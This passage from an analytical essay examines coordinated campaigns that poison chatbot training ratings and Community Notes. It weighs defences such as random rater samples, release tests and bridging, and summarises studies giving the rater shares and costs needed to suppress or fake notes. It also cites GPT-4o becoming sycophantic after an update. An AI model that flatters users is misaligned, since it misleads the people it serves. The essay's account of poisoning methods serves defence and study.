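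*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adjust their data as training proceeds. It tests these guarantees on helpfulness ratings, but with a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer. The guarantees may not apply to the large reward models companies use.

### Recruited raters and tests before release

A company doesn't have to identify the campaigners if it surveys users it selects itself, rather than relying on volunteers. In the hospital example, it could show the chatbot's answers to 100 randomly chosen users. If about 20 disliked the answers, the margin of error would be roughly 8 percentage points, so the 77 percent among volunteers would clearly not reflect users in general.

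The company has to draw this sample from all its users, because if it surveyed only people who had recently asked about the hospital, most respondents might be campaigners.

Several people should also judge each answer. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, a single opinion was too noisy to show that training a reward model had worked. Three annotators judged each pair of answers. When the researchers treated one annotator's opinion as correct, the trained model scored about 60 percent and an untrained one 59. When they used only pairs on which all three agreed, the scores were about 71 and 67.

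This is probably the best defence against a crowd of real users, but it is too expensive to use on every topic, so the company still needs monitoring to choose which topics to sample. The sample can also be wrong when the volunteers are right. Former patients may know something that 100 random users won't, such as that the hospital closed its emergency department last week. When the two groups disagree, staff should therefore check the facts before they discard either set of ratings.

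Tests before release can catch manipulation that other defences miss. Hillel and colleagues found that poisoning barely changed a model's score on a general test, so the company should ask the old and new versions ordinary questions about each flagged topic and compare the answers. Meta's team also checks whether features such as emojis or stock phrases are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. This could reveal a campaign to reward such a feature, but only if someone measures that feature. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

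### Agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes uses a different rule, called bridging, to decide which notes to publish. A note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other, and a simple majority isn't enough. Meta uses a version of the same algorithm, and TikTok has a similar system.

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm assumes that each rating is approximately

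μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is large when the two match. The algorithm estimates all these values from the full set of ratings. X's basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

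Selvam and colleagues compare this to fitting a straight line. Suppose a camp with a viewpoint of +0.5 rates a note 1, and a camp with a viewpoint of −0.5 rates it 0. The line through these points has a height of 0.5 at a viewpoint of 0. Subtracting a μ of 0.17 leaves an i_n of 0.33, and the note stays hidden. (This ignores leniency and a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero.) Adding a thousand more supporters from the first camp doesn't move the line, although it would raise an average a lot. If both camps rate the note 1, the line is flat and i_n is 0.83.

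Bridging would be difficult to use for chatbots. Many people on X rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, so the company would have to show the same answers to many users. It would also need to know which disagreements matter. One dimension is enough on X because it mostly captures political orientation, while chatbot users also disagree about warmth, length and humour. Bridging also doesn't help when both camps share a bad preference. People on the left and the right may both like flattery, so bridging might well not have stopped GPT-4o from becoming sycophantic.

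### Attacks on Community Notes

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to vote down helpful notes with one particular slant and otherwise voted honestly. When they made up about 20 percent of all raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted and treated other notes much as before. Suppressing 90 percent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 percent of raters, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side.

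Part of the reason is a filter that removes raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions. The filter worked while bad raters were rare. In a separate test, where bad raters voted down helpful notes of any slant, it failed once they reached about 12 percent, because their ratings were by then influencing the decisions used to judge them. Account weighting for chatbots could fail in the same way on a topic where the campaign supplies most of the ratings.

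The simulation has limits. It leaves out many of X's safeguards, and even without bad raters the algorithm failed to publish 30 to 40 percent of the helpful notes. Truong and colleagues also picked the bad raters at random, whereas a real campaign would probably come mostly from one side. The algorithm should attribute some of that campaign's votes to the side's viewpoint.

Some cases suggest that far smaller groups can sometimes succeed. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts working together during the 2024 British election. They voted down 97 percent of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Conservative politicians and related accounts, and an unusually high share of the visible notes disappeared. Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and some of their efforts failed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace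 Community Notes* reports that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked subscribers to vote down a note, which lost its "helpful" status within about a day. The journal's researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. Notes can also lose their status through ordinary voting, so neither case proves that the campaign removed the notes. But five accounts among X's more than one million contributors could matter only because each note gets a small part of the ratings.

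The closest thing to a reply from X is the paper by Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes. They mention the simulation as concurrent work and don't dispute its results. They study the opposite attack, in which accounts fake agreement between opposed groups to get a poor note published. They calculate that fewer than ten ratings each would have been enough to publish up to 10.7 percent of the notes with below-median scores.

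The researchers point out that X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. X has also added a check that compares a note's score among ratings X requested from contributors with its score among all ratings. If the two differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. The researchers estimate that faking agreement between the two sides would cost about $30 per note without this check. If X requested ratings from a random 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000.

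These additions mostly don't address the suppression that Truong and colleagues describe. The new check and the four-rating minimum can keep a bad note hidden, but neither can bring back a good note that a campaign has voted down. Only the search for accounts that rate together, which can lead X to discard their ratings, directly addresses suppression. A chatbot company that copies the idea of requested ratings should use them both to restore answers that a campaign has attacked and to block answers it has praised.

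### Five predictions

These predictions are inferences from the precedents, and no study has tested them.

Campaigners will continue to turn to app stores, social media and cancellations before thumbs-downs. They did so with ChatGPT in March 2026 and throughout #Keep4o, because private thumbs-downs attract no press coverage. This prediction might fail mainly because a thumbs-down takes only a second, so organizers may add it to their other requests. Two or three large campaigns that began with coordinated thumbs-downs would refute it.

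If a campaign changes a chatbot's answers through ratings, it will first succeed on a subject few people ask about, such as a small company or a local politician. One person ruined the Metacritic score of *Kunai*, whereas the score of a popular product with many ratings is much harder to change. However, companies may train on so few of the ratings that almost none about obscure subjects are included. If an experiment found that the same number of coordinated ratings changed answers about popular and obscure subjects equally, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

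Outsiders will rarely be able to prove that such a campaign took place. Journalists could report how five accounts had voted on Community Notes, and a content creator could list suspicious reviewers of *Starsand Island*, because the votes and reviews were public. With thumbs, the evidence is on the company's servers. The first confirmed case will therefore probably come from the company, a participant or a leaked set of instructions. This prediction would be wrong if researchers testing chatbots on thousands of small topics every week identified a campaign from sudden changes in the answers alone, and the company later confirmed it.

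AI companies will discount some protests against their own decisions without telling anyone. Valve usually judges complaints about other companies' games, but OpenAI would have to judge a wave of thumbs-downs about itself. The closest precedent is YouTube, which hid dislike counts three years after its own video became the most disliked on the site. A decent argument against this prediction is that a company that ignores angry customers will lose them. Valve also discounted protests that favored its own store. The prediction would be wrong if the large developers published what they exclude and independent auditors found that they treated complaints about themselves like any others.

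Finally, companies will rely more on ratings from people they have recruited or chosen at random, and use volunteered ratings mainly to find problems. Rotten Tomatoes moved its main audience score to confirmed ticket buyers, X now checks volunteered ratings against requested ones, and Meta's character team already relies mainly on trained annotators. The biggest obstacle is cost, since users give millions of ratings for free and annotators have to be paid. If a major developer disclosed that it trained mostly on volunteered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without comparing them with any other group's judgements, that would be clear evidence against this prediction.
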